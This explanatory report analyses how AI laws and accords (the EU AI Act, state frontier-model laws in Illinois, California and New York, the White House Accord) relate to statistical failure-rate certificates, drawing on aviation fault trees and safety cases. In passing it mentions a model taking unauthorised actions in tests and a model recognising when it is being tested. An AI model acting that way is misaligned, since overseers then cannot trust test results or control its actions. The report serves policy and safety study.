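The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or controls a safety function in a medical device. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a measured failure rate. Under Article 15, the system must also maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and the instructions for use must state how accurate it is.

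Neither article gives a number or explains how to treat sampling error. Suppose a company decides that its hiring software may wrongly reject at most 2% of suitable applicants, and in a test the software rejects 15 of 1,000 suitable applicants. The measured rate of 1.5% is below the threshold, but the 95% upper confidence limit of 2.3% is above it. The company could claim a pass based on the measured rate, and a strict assessor could object based on the upper limit.

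A conformity assessment shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Developers carry it out themselves for most of the uses the Act lists. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval. Certificates from an outside body can last four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the developer planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as substantial. The kitchen company's sample certificate, by contrast, would lapse at the first change to the model, its settings or the system around it.

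The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, try to make them fail, and assess and reduce the risks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, but they can do so in words instead of numbers.

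In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit both this code and California's law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). The framework uses one set of procedures for the "catastrophic" risks in the Californian law and the "systemic" risks in the European one. A large developer can evidently prepare such a document, but this requires describing and following a process, which is much easier than establishing a bound on rare failures.

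### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, all three require developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to send the state risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027.

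Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to both DLA Piper and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but the law firms' reading is more reliable.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains no numerical probabilities. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and their developers must have an audit if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. It doesn't define how likely such an incident must be to count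 as material, and developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, and assess its internal controls. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running a test with 500 prompts before each release. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, but the Act sets no standard for how many prompts are enough. Even if none of the 500 answers fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

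A developer could write a stronger promise into its framework, such as releasing a model only if the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of a certain failure is below 1 in 100,000. The Act would make this promise binding, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and an auditor could check the 300,000 failure-free runs that support the claim. But the Act also gives developers a reason to leave numerical limits out of their frameworks, since they would be bound by any they included.

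The Act's ban on misleading statements may matter more for statistical claims. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it announced after 500 clean tests that its model could never help anyone make a weapon. Publishing the upper limit on the failure rate and the test conditions would be safer.

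Outsiders may not be able to check much of this, because the developer can redact the published audit report to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI assessors but do not require developers to hire them or undergo an audit before releasing a system. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants for designation must disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. If someone sues over harm, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

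An earlier draft included a standards commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law contains neither, so any numerical standard would have to come from the agency's criteria or from the assessors.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. They must describe the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Their reports must state the audit's limitations, including matters they didn't assess and material gaps in the evidence.

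An honest auditor could use the limitations section to report most of what a technical certificate would contain. After 1,000 clean runs, for example, the auditor could write that the failure rate might still be 0.3%, that the test used one set of decoding settings, and that nobody measured how many failures the judge missed. The law doesn't specifically require these statements. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones are available, so the quality of their reports will depend on standards that may not exist yet.

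These laws may lead to stricter ones. MLex (2026) describes them as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, and two members of the US Congress have circulated a draft that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations, according to DLA Piper.

### The White House Accord and the UK roadmap

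On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

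The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise of controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this commitment is stricter than anything in the laws above. No test can show that a model will never do these things. A developer also cannot guarantee this through the model alone, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every harmful command some probability.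 Access controls could block many of those commands if the controls themselves have no faults. More realistically, an auditor would check whether the controls exist and how often they fail in tests.

Britain has no comparable requirement. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to help British companies that check other organisations' AI systems. The roadmap defines assurance broadly, as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. A sound statistical certificate would meet this definition, but so would a review of a company's procedures. The department counted 524 assurance companies in 2024 and estimated that the market could grow from about £1 billion to £18.8 billion by 2035. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026.

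### How aviation meets a numerical target

Civil aviation regulators do set numerical targets. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner system is about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show by testing alone that a system meets this limit, so engineers break the system into parts and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause the catastrophe.

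Suppose an aircraft loses a vital function only if two computers fail in the same hour and a monitor then fails to switch to a backup. If each computer fails at most once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses at most one case in 100, the combined rate is at most

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-4}\times10^{-2}=10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

A test of 30,000 hours without failures would support the figure for each computer at 95% confidence, and 300 successful trials would support the figure for the monitor. All three limits would then hold together with at least 85% confidence. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the parts fail independently, so engineers also have to show that a fire, a power cut or a shared design fault couldn't disable several parts at once.

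Engineers don't normally assign a separate failure rate to the software in those computers. DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept, requires more evidence the more dangerous a software fault would be. For the most critical programs, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also test every condition in every decision. For example, a program might apply the brakes only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test has to show that the brakes stay off when the pilot has pulled the lever but the wheels are off the ground, and another that they stay off when the wheels are on the ground but the pilot hasn't pulled the lever.

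Trained models lack most of this evidence:

- Developers can write down how a model should behave, but they can't trace a requirement to particular weights.
- A single prompt runs almost all of the code in a typical language model, so a test can cover the code completely and still say almost nothing about other prompts.
- A fault tree needs independent parts, or a measurement of how their failures are related. A model and its filter may fail on the same requests.
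- Engineers define the speeds, altitudes and weather in which an aircraft may fly, while a chatbot's users can type anything.

Developers can still use aviation's methods on the ordinary software around a model. If a payment program rejects any refund above £100, engineers can trace and test that rule as they would a rule in aircraft software. The AI agent may still approve the wrong refunds, but each mistake can cost no more than £100.

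### Safety cases

Engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training and fine-tuning) or deploy.

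A measured failure rate would be one piece of evidence in such an argument. For example, the kitchen company claims that its assistant is acceptably safe for answering customers' first messages until the end of December. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 3 answers in 10,000 contain dangerous advice | 10,000 clean answers, at 95% confidence |
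| The reviewers notice dangerous advice | their results on answers with known faults |
| Customers' messages will stay similar | a monthly comparison with the test messages |
| At most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 injures someone | accident reports and interviews with customers |
| The remaining number of injuries is acceptable | a judgement by the company or a regulator |

With a million first messages a day, the first and fourth claims allow up to 0.3 injuries a day, or about 110 a year. If each limit has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The sample certificate gives only the first limit, so its readers might not realise that it could allow this many injuries. A safety case would require somebody to estimate the number of injuries and defend the estimate. The company might then add a filter, or stop the assistant from answering questions about gas and electricity.

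A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that their work had suffered because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. As well as checking that each claim has a document attached, reviewers of an AI safety case would therefore have to look for reasons the evidence might mislead, such as the model recognising when it is being tested.

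### When internal tests stop a release

Developers can also act on test results without any certificate. For example, a developer could cancel a release if internal tests showed that the new model often took unauthorised actions.

Stopping a release takes much less evidence than certifying one. Suppose a developer will accept at most one serious failure in 1,000 tasks, and a model fails 5 times in 500. If the model met the standard, a result this bad would occur about 0.02% of the time, so the developer can reject the model with confidence. Showing that a model meets the standard would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Tests that are too small or too artificial to support a certificate can therefore still reveal an unsafe model.

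None of the schemes in the table sets a failure rate at which a company must cancel a release. Two companies with similar results could therefore make opposite decisions, and either could later change its standard. If a developer published a framework with a numerical threshold, its release decisions would be easier to check, and the Illinois law would require it to comply with the framework.

### How much should depend on certificates?

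Some critics think it is too early to build rules around outside checks of AI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised concerns about the 2025 draft of AB 1405, which covered rules for auditors, because the auditing industry is still developing and audits are costly, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The technical evidence supports a similar objection to certificates. Kaur's calculations show that existing benchmarks are far too small to test claims about rare catastrophes, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify claims of extreme reliability for complex software. These arguments are strong against a certificate that a general chatbot will never cause a disaster, but weaker against one for a form-filling program with five possible outputs.

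Supporters of the new laws argue that society shouldn't wait for perfect methods. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, compares AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments regulated rather than banned. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that AI poses significant risks without effective guardrails and that independent evaluations will help to keep it safe and beneficial. Their reasoning also supports a modest statistical certificate, though neither asks for one. A system that fails on 1% of requests has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a failure, so even a small test would keep the worst products off the market.

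Customers may read more into a modest certificate than it contains. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the White House Accord's audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. That confidence would be justified only if the auditors published what they tested and how often it failed. California's laws address part of this problem by requiring the state to announce that registering an auditor, or publishing criteria for assessors, is not an endorsement.

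Another approach relies less on the decision before release and more on monitoring, staged release and regular renewal. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts with real prompts during deployment. Developers already release some models in stages. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. Illinois will require yearly audits and will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it.

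The rule for zero failures shows how quickly a staged release can grow. If the monitor catches every failure and finds none in $n$ independent requests, then at 95% confidence the expected number of failures in the next $m$ similar requests is at most

$$m\,r_{\max}\approx\frac{3m}{n}$$

After 100,000 requests without a failure, the next stage could therefore bring up to six failures on average if it has 200,000 requests, and up to 30 if it has a million. This estimate is a better basis for a decision than a laboratory test because the requests come from real users. But banks and technology companies may use a model very differently from the general public and are less likely to try to misuse it, so a first stage without failures may not predict the failure rate in the second.

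Monitoring also detects failures only after they have happened. If a shop's AI assistant fails, the company can apologise, correct the fault and test again. But when a failure could injure more than 50 people, even one is unacceptable, so the developer has to obtain the evidence before release or limit what the system can do.
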